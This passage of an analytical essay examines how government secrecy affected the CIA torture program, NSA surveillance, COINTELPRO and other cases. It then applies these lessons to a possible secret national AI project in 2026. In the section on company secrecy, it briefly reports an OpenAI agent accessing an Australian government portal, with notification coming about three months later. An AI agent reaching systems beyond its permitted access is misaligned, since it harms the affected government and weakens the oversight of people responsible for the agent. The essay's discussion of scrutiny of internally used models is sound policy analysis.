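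Guantánamo offers a closer comparison with the CIA's prisons. The Defense Department announced the prison in December 2001, released photographs of the first prisoners the following month, and let the Red Cross visit. The government has held about 780 men there, most of them without charge, and this has been publicly known for more than two decades. The government therefore did not need secrecy to start, expand or continue indefinite detention without trial.

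The interrogations at Guantánamo were less open. On 2 December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld secretly approved a list of coercive techniques, while interrogators were questioning a Saudi prisoner, Mohammed al-Qahtani, for up to twenty hours a day. The official in charge of the military commissions later concluded that al-Qahtani's treatment amounted to torture. But in mid-December Navy investigators at the base told Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, what they had learned. Mora objected repeatedly and threatened to put his objections in a signed memorandum. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval on 15 January 2003.

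The public knew nothing about this dispute at the time. Mora succeeded because the military had not confined the information to people who supported the techniques. The CIA, by contrast, used its own techniques for more than a year and a half before its inspector general's review led it to suspend them. The comparison isn't perfect, since Rumsfeld approved a milder list of techniques in April 2003 and prisoners held by the military in Iraq were later abused.

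Kutz's second example, assassination, shows how a norm can collapse in public. President Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976. On Israeli television in July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel criticized the country's targeted killings, and in a poll that August, 68 percent of Americans disapproved of them. In a 2012 speech, John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, defended American drone strikes as necessary, proportionate and humane. By 2014, after more than a thousand American drone strikes in Afghanistan and nearly 400 in Pakistan, 66 percent of American voters supported drone strikes abroad.

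Drone strikes are a less clear case than torture, as Kutz acknowledges, because international law permits some killing in self-defense. They were also a shallow secret for years, since the government would not officially confirm the CIA's strikes in Pakistan even as newspapers counted them. The strikes multiplied while the public knew roughly what was happening and largely approved. The boat strikes that President Trump began announcing in 2025 were concealed even less. Leaders may not need to hide an action if the public accepts their justification for it.

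### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors linked to the American atomic bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to study how the body retains it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, took over the project in January 1947 and considered releasing a report on two of the patients. The project's former deputy medical director saw no security objection, but a declassification officer warned of a "devastating lawsuit", and the AEC kept the report secret, according to *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter in the 1995 report of the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). Deseret News reported in *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) that the AEC, in a 1947 memo, ordered officials to classify documents on human experiments that might "have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

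In April 1947 the AEC also set conditions for future experiments. Doctors had to expect that the patient might benefit, and at least two of them had to certify in writing that he understood and was willing. All seventeen plutonium injections before then had met neither condition. The AEC then declassified only the secret experiments that met the conditions, so officials used a rule meant to protect patients to decide which violations to hide. ACHRE found that even the rule barely circulated among the AEC's researchers.

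The AEC's secrecy came after these injections, so it cannot have caused them. Wartime secrecy might have contributed, because plutonium's existence was classified until August 1945 and doctors could not have told their patients what it was. But only three of the seventeen injections took place before then. Doctors at the time often experimented on patients without asking, which probably explains more than the classification does.

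Later research supports this reading. ACHRE found that after about 1950, officials rarely classified the existence of radiation experiments on people, yet some researchers still did not obtain proper consent. In the Tuskegee study, which had nothing to do with national security, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for forty years and published the results in medical journals. Officials ended the study in 1972, a few months after the Associated Press reported it to a wider public.

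Secrecy did much to delay correction. The AEC's main report on the plutonium injections shaped safety procedures for nuclear workers, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. The AEC also denied experimenting on humans while one of its divisions was advertising its successes in such research, and officials used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants for studies of fallout. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the radiation itself had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failure to be honest about it.

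Stricter laws may not fully solve this problem. The United States now generally requires environmental review and public comment before anyone deliberately releases pollutants. But ACHRE warned that secrecy can undermine these procedures, and was not certain that current law would prevent another Green Run, a secret release of radioactive iodine from a weapons plant in Washington State in 1949.

### The FBI and CIA before 1975

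In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated decades of domestic spying. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI had run secret campaigns, known as COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups, including the Communist Party, civil rights organizations and the Ku Klux Klan. In 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The CIA opened and photographed more than 200,000 letters between 1953 and 1973, though opening other people's mail was a federal crime.

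Officials in these programs sometimes knew they were breaking the law. In a 1966 internal memorandum, the FBI acknowledged that its burglaries were illegal and described how it kept records of them outside its normal files. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence work for most of the 1960s, told the Church Committee that he had never heard anyone ask whether an operation was lawful or ethical.

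Secrecy need not have been the original cause of the FBI's COINTELPRO programs. Presidents of both parties had asked the FBI for political intelligence, and the agencies lacked the legal routines that Congress and the Justice Department later imposed. But the way COINTELPRO ended suggests that secrecy helped it last. On 8 March 1971, burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers and members of Congress. Seven weeks later J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, formally closed the programs, citing security. His values had presumably not changed in that time, but he could no longer count on secrecy. The Church Committee found that a few similar operations continued after the closure.

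### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the work the treaty banned. It hid much of this work in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

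The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so the secrecy of the 1970s did not start the program. But secrecy let the Soviet Union build a far larger program while belonging to the treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and an open program of that size would have destroyed it. This case is the best evidence that secrecy affects the scale of violations.

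Secrecy also discouraged refusal. Many of the scientists believed that the Americans had a hidden program, though President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Alibek said he believed this until he toured former American facilities in late 1991 and found no sign of a program. He left for the United States the next year. But the case is a poor guide to how secrecy weakens restraint in a democracy, because Soviet citizens had no free press or independent courts they could have used to stop the program, even if they had known about it.

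### Warrantless surveillance by the NSA

On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international communications without court warrants and to collect records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk. For well over a year, John Yoo, who later drafted the interrogation opinions, was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel with access to the program. He wrote that the program was lawful, and the vice president's office refused to let the NSA's lawyers read his analysis.

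In 2003, after Yoo left, the White House gave Patrick Philbin and then Jack Goldsmith access to the program. They found serious errors in Yoo's work, including a failure to deal properly with the statute that restricts wiretapping, and concluded that they could not defend part of the program. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed and refused to certify the program. On 10 March 2004 two White House officials visited Attorney General John Ashcroft, who was seriously ill in the hospital, and asked him to sign instead. He refused. Bush renewed the program without the Justice Department's approval, but agreed to change it after Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk later that month.

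The New York Times did not reveal the warrantless wiretapping until December 2005, so publicity cannot explain the change. The president, the threat of terrorism and the statute were the same as before. The main difference was that several more lawyers, with no stake in defending Yoo's conclusions, could read the secret documents. When inspectors general reviewed the program in 2009, the Justice Department's inspector general said it was inappropriate to rely on one lawyer for the original legal assessment.

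The correction was limited, since most of the program continued and in July 2004 a secret court authorized the NSA to resume collecting internet records. The correction also depended on who the new lawyers were, since others might have endorsed Yoo's opinion. But Goldsmith and Philbin also found fault with Yoo's work on interrogation, which suggests that his opinions lasted partly because so few lawyers could examine them.

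### Programs that never become cases

These examples are weak evidence that secrecy causes violations, because investigators and historians study secret programs mainly when something has gone wrong. Suppose a government runs a hundred secret programs and a hundred open ones, and ten of each break the law. If researchers examine only the ten secret programs that broke the law, every secret program they know about will be a violator, even though open programs broke the law just as often.

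Some secret programs kept to the rules, as far as anyone knows. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988, and nobody has written a long study of whether that program complied with the law. Overlooking such programs can make violations seem more common than they are, but the best-hidden violations may also never become known. Nobody can count the compliant programs or the hidden violations, so the rate at which secret programs break rules is unknown.

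Comparing one program with itself over time avoids part of the problem. At the NSA, the program and its purpose stayed much the same while the number of independent readers grew. Such comparisons still come from programs that ended up in the news, but they at least show what changed when more people gained access.

### Experiments on accountability

In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how people think when they expect to explain themselves. He asked participants for their thoughts on three controversial issues. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose opinions they did not know. Participants who knew their audience's views shifted their own views toward the audience's. Those who expected an audience with unknown views thought about the issues in more complex ways and anticipated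 objections from several directions, a habit Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research that followed and concluded that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes bias worse. It helps most when people know, before making up their minds, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision, and whose views they don't know. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said most kinds of accountability do not improve judgment.

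These findings suggest that secrecy affected who reviewed the CIA program and when. Interrogators were accountable to headquarters and reported to it constantly, but they knew what headquarters wanted to hear. Yoo likewise knew what the agency wanted from his opinions. Compartment rules let the program's supporters choose who knew about it, and by the time less predictable reviewers such as the inspector general examined it, everyone involved had past decisions to defend.

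The research also gives reasons to doubt that exposure is a cure. Officials who face a hostile audience only after making a decision may become more stubborn. Most of the evidence also comes from volunteers with little at stake, not from officials who thought a mistake could kill thousands of people. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warns that accountability is "no panacea" for intelligence agencies and recommends careful field trials before they adopt new forms of it.

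### Experiments on public attitudes

An official may also behave better because he expects voters to punish secrecy. In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), the political scientist Rachel Myrick tested whether they would. She ran three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Respondents read two stories about foreign crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The government told the public about its intervention in one story and kept it completely secret in the other. Respondents rated their approval on a seven-point scale, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

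| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before respondents knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and weapons, or a small military force | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Military force, sometimes against public opinion | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Secrecy that experts agreed would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Respondents disliked secrecy, especially when it served no purpose, but they cared far more about whether the operation succeeded. Success raised their approval even though every version said many civilians had been killed or wounded. Myrick found no evidence that people objected more to secrecy when the operation involved military force or when most of the public opposed it. In a fourth sample, she gave respondents all the information at once and got similar results.

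None of the stories described the government breaking the law, so the experiments do not measure how people react to secret torture. They suggest that a leader confident of success has little to fear from voters over secrecy itself. That gives officials a strong incentive to claim success, as the CIA did. The results also suggest that a secret program may escape more restraint by excluding lawyers, judges and foreign partners than by excluding voters.

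### Can publicity make things worse?

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken international rules, contrary to what the usual case against secrecy assumes. A government may obey a rule partly because it believes that others do. If a monitor reveals that several states have been cheating, the government learns that compliance is lower than it thought and has less reason to restrain itself. The revelation may also alarm the cheaters' rivals into breaking the rule themselves. In an early presentation of the argument, Carnegie and Carson (2014) compared this effect with findings in criminology that publicizing drug use and other deviant behavior can encourage it.

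The argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons. In 1969 Henry Kissinger advised President Nixon that the United States might at least keep Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming an established international fact. Public confirmation could have pressured Arab governments to seek their own. The argument also has some support in the case of torture, from the Gambian politician who cited Guantánamo to defend his government's detention of prisoners.

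But secrecy can also make other states seem less law-abiding than they are. Soviet scientists worked on banned weapons believing that the Americans were doing the same. Also, Carnegie and Carson ask whether other states will keep obeying a rule after learning of a violation, which is a different question from whether an agency obeys it when nobody can see. Disclosure could weaken a treaty abroad while restraining officials at home. This is a reason to report some violations to courts, inspectors or legislators before announcing them to the world, but not to keep them from everyone.

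Michael Poznansky, in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), sees secrecy as a sign that a norm still has force. He studied American attempts to overthrow foreign governments after the Second World War, when the UN Charter had strengthened the rule against intervention. Leaders tended to act openly when they had a plausible legal justification and covertly when they did not. Trying to hide an operation can also limit what leaders do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy cut back the air strikes to conceal the American role, and the invasion failed.

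On this view, secrecy mostly follows from the decision to break a rule, and the rule still limits how far leaders go. This convincingly explains why leaders hide violations, but it doesn't rule out that secrecy also affects whether they commit them. Myrick cites a 2018 study by Joseph and Poznansky that found the United States avoids covert operations in countries with dense communications networks, where exposure is more likely. If officials give up some operations because they expect exposure, expecting secrecy must make others more likely.

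Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy* (2007) argues, in d'Ambruoso's summary, that monitoring of how democracies treat prisoners led torturers to adopt methods that leave no marks. Kutz notes that most democracies largely abandoned severe beatings, burns and electric shocks after the 1960s, and that some turned to forced positions, cold, sleeplessness and near-drowning. The CIA's techniques fit this pattern. Victims of these methods are not necessarily better off. A UN mental health officer quoted by d'Ambruoso said that released prisoners without scars could not explain to their communities why they had given up names, and that the shame could cause severe trauma.

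If Rejali is right, monitors who look only for injuries can miss torture. A doctor who examines a prisoner briefly may not notice that he has gone a week without sleep. A delegate who can interview him privately, or an investigator who can read the interrogation logs, is more likely to find out. Rejali's history also implies that torturers pay close attention to what outsiders can detect, which supports the idea that visibility affects conduct, even if it sometimes changes only the method.

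### Start, scale, duration and correction

The evidence supports only a weak form of the claim that secrecy starts violations. Americans tortured prisoners in the Philippines without a classification system, and the CIA program began because leaders wanted fewer restrictions and lawyers loosened them. But some of the people who carried out the program relied on secrecy. The Senate committee found that before interrogators used the techniques on Abu Zubaydah, they asked headquarters for assurances that he would stay incommunicado for life. They might have gone ahead without them, but the request shows that concealment mattered to them.

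The evidence is mixed on whether secrecy increases the scale of violations. Secrecy let the Soviet Union run an enormous banned program, but a secret program also needs hidden sites, cleared staff and partners who keep quiet, which can limit its size. The military held more than six times as many people at Guantánamo as the CIA is known to have held in its prisons, and many thousands more in Iraq. Secrecy made it easier for the CIA to treat its prisoners brutally and to detain some who did not meet its own standard for detention, but it probably also limited how many people the CIA could hold.

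Secrecy can prolong a violation when the people it depends on would withdraw their support if others found out. Hoover closed COINTELPRO after the burglary of an FBI office, and at least one host government made the CIA close its prison after the Washington Post's 2005 story on the secret prisons. Secrecy matters much less when the public accepts the conduct or pays little attention to it, as happened with Guantánamo and the Tuskegee study.

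The strongest evidence is that secrecy delays correction. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval within weeks of Mora learning about the interrogations, and Bush changed the surveillance program after more lawyers read the secret analysis. In both cases the objectors already worked for the government, and the correction came before any public exposure. Access did not always lead to correction. Ashcroft reportedly learned how often the CIA had waterboarded a prisoner and did not object. But nobody could correct a program they did not know about, and compartment rules let the CIA program's supporters decide who knew.

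## How much government AI work is already secret, and who proposes a secret national project?

As of early December 2026, no country is publicly known to have a secret national AI project. American agencies do run classified tests of commercial AI models and use such models on classified networks. Most of this work is what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because the public knows it goes on but cannot see the results.

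### A classified test for private models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It requires several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable AI models are in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not define that term, and the agencies had until 1 August to define it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

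The order rules out mandatory licensing, and a company can decline to hand over its model. But it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, and the government need only share the result "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The order itself attaches no duties to the label, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company whose model the NSA has labeled might therefore wonder whether the next step will be voluntary.

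The case for classifying the benchmark is that adversaries could otherwise work out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Outside researchers cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The security argument is strong for the test questions but much weaker for the number of models tested or the general reasons for the threshold, which would do little to help a hacker.

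The government has also become less open about the Commerce Department's AI testing. Hickok writes that days after the order, news emerged that the administration had asked the department's AI testing center to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) confirmed that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry about political influence on the findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring the center more attention and money.

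Nothing reported so far suggests that the center's findings became classified, but an agency can withhold findings from the public without classifying them. The center's earlier openness was also limited. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements giving its parent institute access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models never provided for public transparency and did not cover every leading developer.

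### Secret computing and the Super Intelligence Force

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers how the military and the intelligence agencies use AI. He ordered a plan for AI computing facilities with "high security requirements" and exchanges where agencies can share data and models. A classified annex was to follow within 90 days.

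Agencies are mainly supposed to adapt commercial models, but the memorandum lets them "develop AI technologies internally" when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. This is the closest published policy comes to permitting a secret AI project, but it is far from an instruction to build the world's most capable system.

President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject also had a classified annex, so the new annex alone is not evidence that secrecy is growing. But the Biden administration also published a list of AI uses it prohibited in national security work. Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". The replacement still forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law.

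Outsiders cannot tell how much the intelligence agencies spend on AI computing. The government publishes the total for the National Intelligence Program, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, but not what each agency spends or buys. Company announcements give a hint of the demand. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, including for Secret and Top Secret work. That figure is the most one supplier plans to invest for the whole government, so it does not reveal any agency's budget.

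In October 2026, Trump chose the director of national intelligence to run a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, so the name makes the project sound more ambitious than the facts support. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI office adopted the term in November and kept its existing programs.

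The force's announced work is fairly public. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that in early December government officials and the companies discussed how to carry out a voluntary safety accord from September. The companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

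Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon's chief technology officer reflects a view of AI model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. His inference is reasonable, but it rests largely on who got the jobs, and the force could still publish most of what it does.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

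A contract dispute in early 2026 revealed some of what the government does with AI on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first leading AI developer to deploy its models on those networks, and that agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance inside the United States or weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon now insisted on "any lawful use", and Amodei refused.

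The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and asked only for permission to use the model "for all lawful purposes". But he and Amodei disagreed about what the law forbids. Amodei said agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. If Amodei is right about the law, the Pentagon could obey it and still do much of what he feared.

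The government's best argument is that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide what the military may do. The White House's June memorandum set a policy that no company may be able to block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate it, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. An army has good reason to refuse equipment that its manufacturer could switch off during a battle. A limit written into a contract is less dangerous, because commanders know about it when they plan.

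On a classified network, "lawful" would mean whatever the government's lawyers decided it meant, possibly in an opinion that the company could not read.

On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record justifying these actions as "slim" and found that the government had misapplied one procurement statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out.

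A federal appeals court in Washington then upheld a second designation, under a different statute, by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the version already in use. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had criticized him.

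On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, have agreed to deploy their AI on the War Department's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

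### Can the government classify AI research?

Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The executive order that governs it also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. A company that uses its own money to find a better way to train models can therefore usually publish it. The government would need some other legal power to stop the company.

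| Legal tool | What it lets the government do | Main limit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on classification | Restrict information it owns, produces or controls | Does not reach a company's independent research |
| Atomic Energy Act | Restrict nuclear weapons information, whoever produces it | Covers an AI model only if the model contains or generates such information |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret | Applies only once somebody seeks a patent |
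| Contracts and security clearances | Make secrecy a condition of money, data or access | Binds only people and companies that agree |

Lawyers call nuclear weapons information "born secret" because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it from the moment it exists. A physicist with no clearance or government contract can create a secret by working out a bomb design at home. Under the existing rule, a chatbot that explained how to build a hydrogen bomb could also be producing restricted information.

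Congress would have to pass a new law to extend the rule to AI research in general, and it would struggle to define what the law covered. Few people outside weapons programs need to know how to compress plutonium, but the methods used to train the most powerful models are also used in translation software and medical research, and people around the world already know many of them.

Such a law might also violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a ban. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though its author had based it on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no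 appeals court decided whether the born secret rule was constitutional.

AI researchers could also cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, are a harder case. People cannot read them as an explanation of anything, so the government could argue that publishing them is more like exporting a machine than printing an article. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

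More than 6,000 patent secrecy orders are in force, some on inventions that private inventors made without government money. Inventors can seek compensation if they obey an order and can go to prison for up to two years if they break it. The orders would do little to control AI research, because a company can keep its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

Contracts are much more useful to the government. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. He had to give up the profits from his book about the fall of Saigon, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. A national AI project could require similar promises from every employee and contractor without a new law. The government may not use its contracts to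 punish protected speech, but judges can view the same dispute very differently, as they did in the two Anthropic rulings.

### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a secret national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence." He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The leading researchers would move into a secure facility, and the AI companies would work with the government much as defense contractors do.

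He has three main reasons. First, AI companies cannot protect their methods and model weights from Chinese spies, and a theft could wipe out the American lead. Second, a secure lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments to work on safety, which competing companies may feel unable to do. Third, he thinks such a militarily powerful technology belongs under a constitutional chain of command rather than a chief executive. It is much less certain whether that chain of command would restrain a secret project.

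In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give their orders its highest priority. The commission did not ask for the program to be secret. Critics said it offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

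*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, examines what a government project would require. It warns that foreign agents could steal from or sabotage AI data centers, and that the centers depend on components made in China. It argues that work on secure facilities should begin early because they take years to build.

The security argument is the most persuasive of these, but it supports less secrecy than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. Protecting model weights and training methods from theft does not require hiding that a project exists, who runs it or what rules it follows. The project could also disclose its methods to legislators without making them public.

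Others reject the comparison itself. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government started and controlled the work on the atomic bomb and understood the science, whereas private companies lead in AI. Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would respond to such a project, possibly by sabotaging it. This objection applies to an open project too, and hiding one might only make China more suspicious.

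The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes nearly the opposite. It calls for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. That would remove much of the reason to steal secrets, but it depends on rival states agreeing to the delay. Because states might cheat, the AI Futures Project also published a supplement on covert AI projects.

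### Could one exist already?

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to scientific research. The White House compares it to the Manhattan Project, but the historian Adam Tooze observes in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* (2026) that the main figures in AI today are private businessmen. The program is also public. The June memorandum gives it national security work that may well be classified, but no published document assigns it to build the most capable AI system.

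A project at the frontier would be hard to hide completely because it would need huge amounts of chips and electricity, as well as researchers whose absence colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A similar silence would reveal less now because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. A smaller project that trained an existing model further on classified data would be far easier to hide. Anthropic has openly supplied custom models to national security customers, so the public already knows that classified versions exist.

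Less is known about China. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it openly funds laboratories, chip factories and computing centers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University studied 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and based only on contracts the military chose to publish.

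The best evidence of a secret Chinese project concerns chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the state had organized a secret effort to build the machines that make advanced chips, and had a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory where some engineers worked under false names. China is evidently willing to hide major work on technology that AI depends on, but this does not show that it has a secret project to build AGI.

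Much of the case for an American project depends on what China is doing, so the thin evidence about that is a serious weakness. Many Soviet biological weapons scientists, after all, were wrong about their American rivals. In the June memorandum, the White House told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. The agencies may know more than the public does, but outsiders cannot check an argument that rests on classified intelligence.

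### What companies keep to themselves

Private companies already keep some of their most capable models secret without government classification. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything that capable for months. Outsiders learned of the model because OpenAI chose to announce it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, warned that companies could use their best systems internally to speed up AI research, with little outside scrutiny.

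Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a model secret. They want to protect trade secrets, and the model may be unsafe to release before testing is finished. But government officials might have to rely on the developer to learn what the country's most powerful AI system can do. Developers have promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that developers can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

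Secrecy also affects how soon the people harmed by an AI system hear about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, accessed an Australian government portal. OpenAI notified the Australian government in September. It is unclear from the dates alone whether the company was slow to discover the access or slow to report it. In either case, Australian officials went about three months without a warning from OpenAI, although no classification rule prevented the company from giving one.

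## Would the checks that failed at the CIA hold in a secret AI project?

The CIA program broke a rule that almost everyone involved knew well. A secret AI project would work under rules that are newer, vaguer and sometimes only voluntary, so the comparison has to start with which rules the project could break.

### Which rules could such a project break?

By 2001, a treaty, a criminal statute, past convictions and decades of military training supported the prohibition of torture. The rules an AI project would most likely have are less well supported.

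| Possible norm | What supported it in late 2026 | Compared with the torture ban in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Test a powerful model before using it | Mostly voluntary promises; the June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory licensing | Much weaker |
| Do not spy on Americans without legal authority | The Constitution, a 1978 statute with criminal penalties and a special court | Similar in strength, with larger gaps |
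| Keep people in control of lethal force | The laws of war and a 2023 Defense Department directive | Weaker, because the directive leaves its main term undefined |
| Obey treaty limits on AI development | No such treaty | Nothing yet to internalize |

Domestic surveillance is the closest match. After the Church Committee's investigation, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which made unauthorized wiretapping by officials a crime. President Bush bypassed the Act in October 2001 with the help of one lawyer's secret opinion, so this norm has already failed in secret once. The Act also permits a lot of surveillance. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, notes that the government monitored nearly 300,000 foreign targets under Section 702 of the Act in 2024. The government needed no individual warrants, even though the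 monitoring included the targets' messages to and from Americans.

The rule on lethal force is easier to evade. The 2023 directive requires commanders to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Patel notes that it doesn't define "appropriate" or specify who decides. A lawyer who wanted to approve a nearly autonomous weapon would hardly need to stretch that word the way Jay Bybee stretched "severe" to approve waterboarding.

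The torture ban gave way in secret, and weaker norms on surveillance and the use of force would probably give way faster, because they protect people outside the project and get in its way. Testing norms are less likely to erode this way, because testing also protects the people who will rely on the model. A general has his own reasons to want to know whether a system works before a battle, but he has less reason to wait for the results if he believes an enemy is about to deploy a better one.

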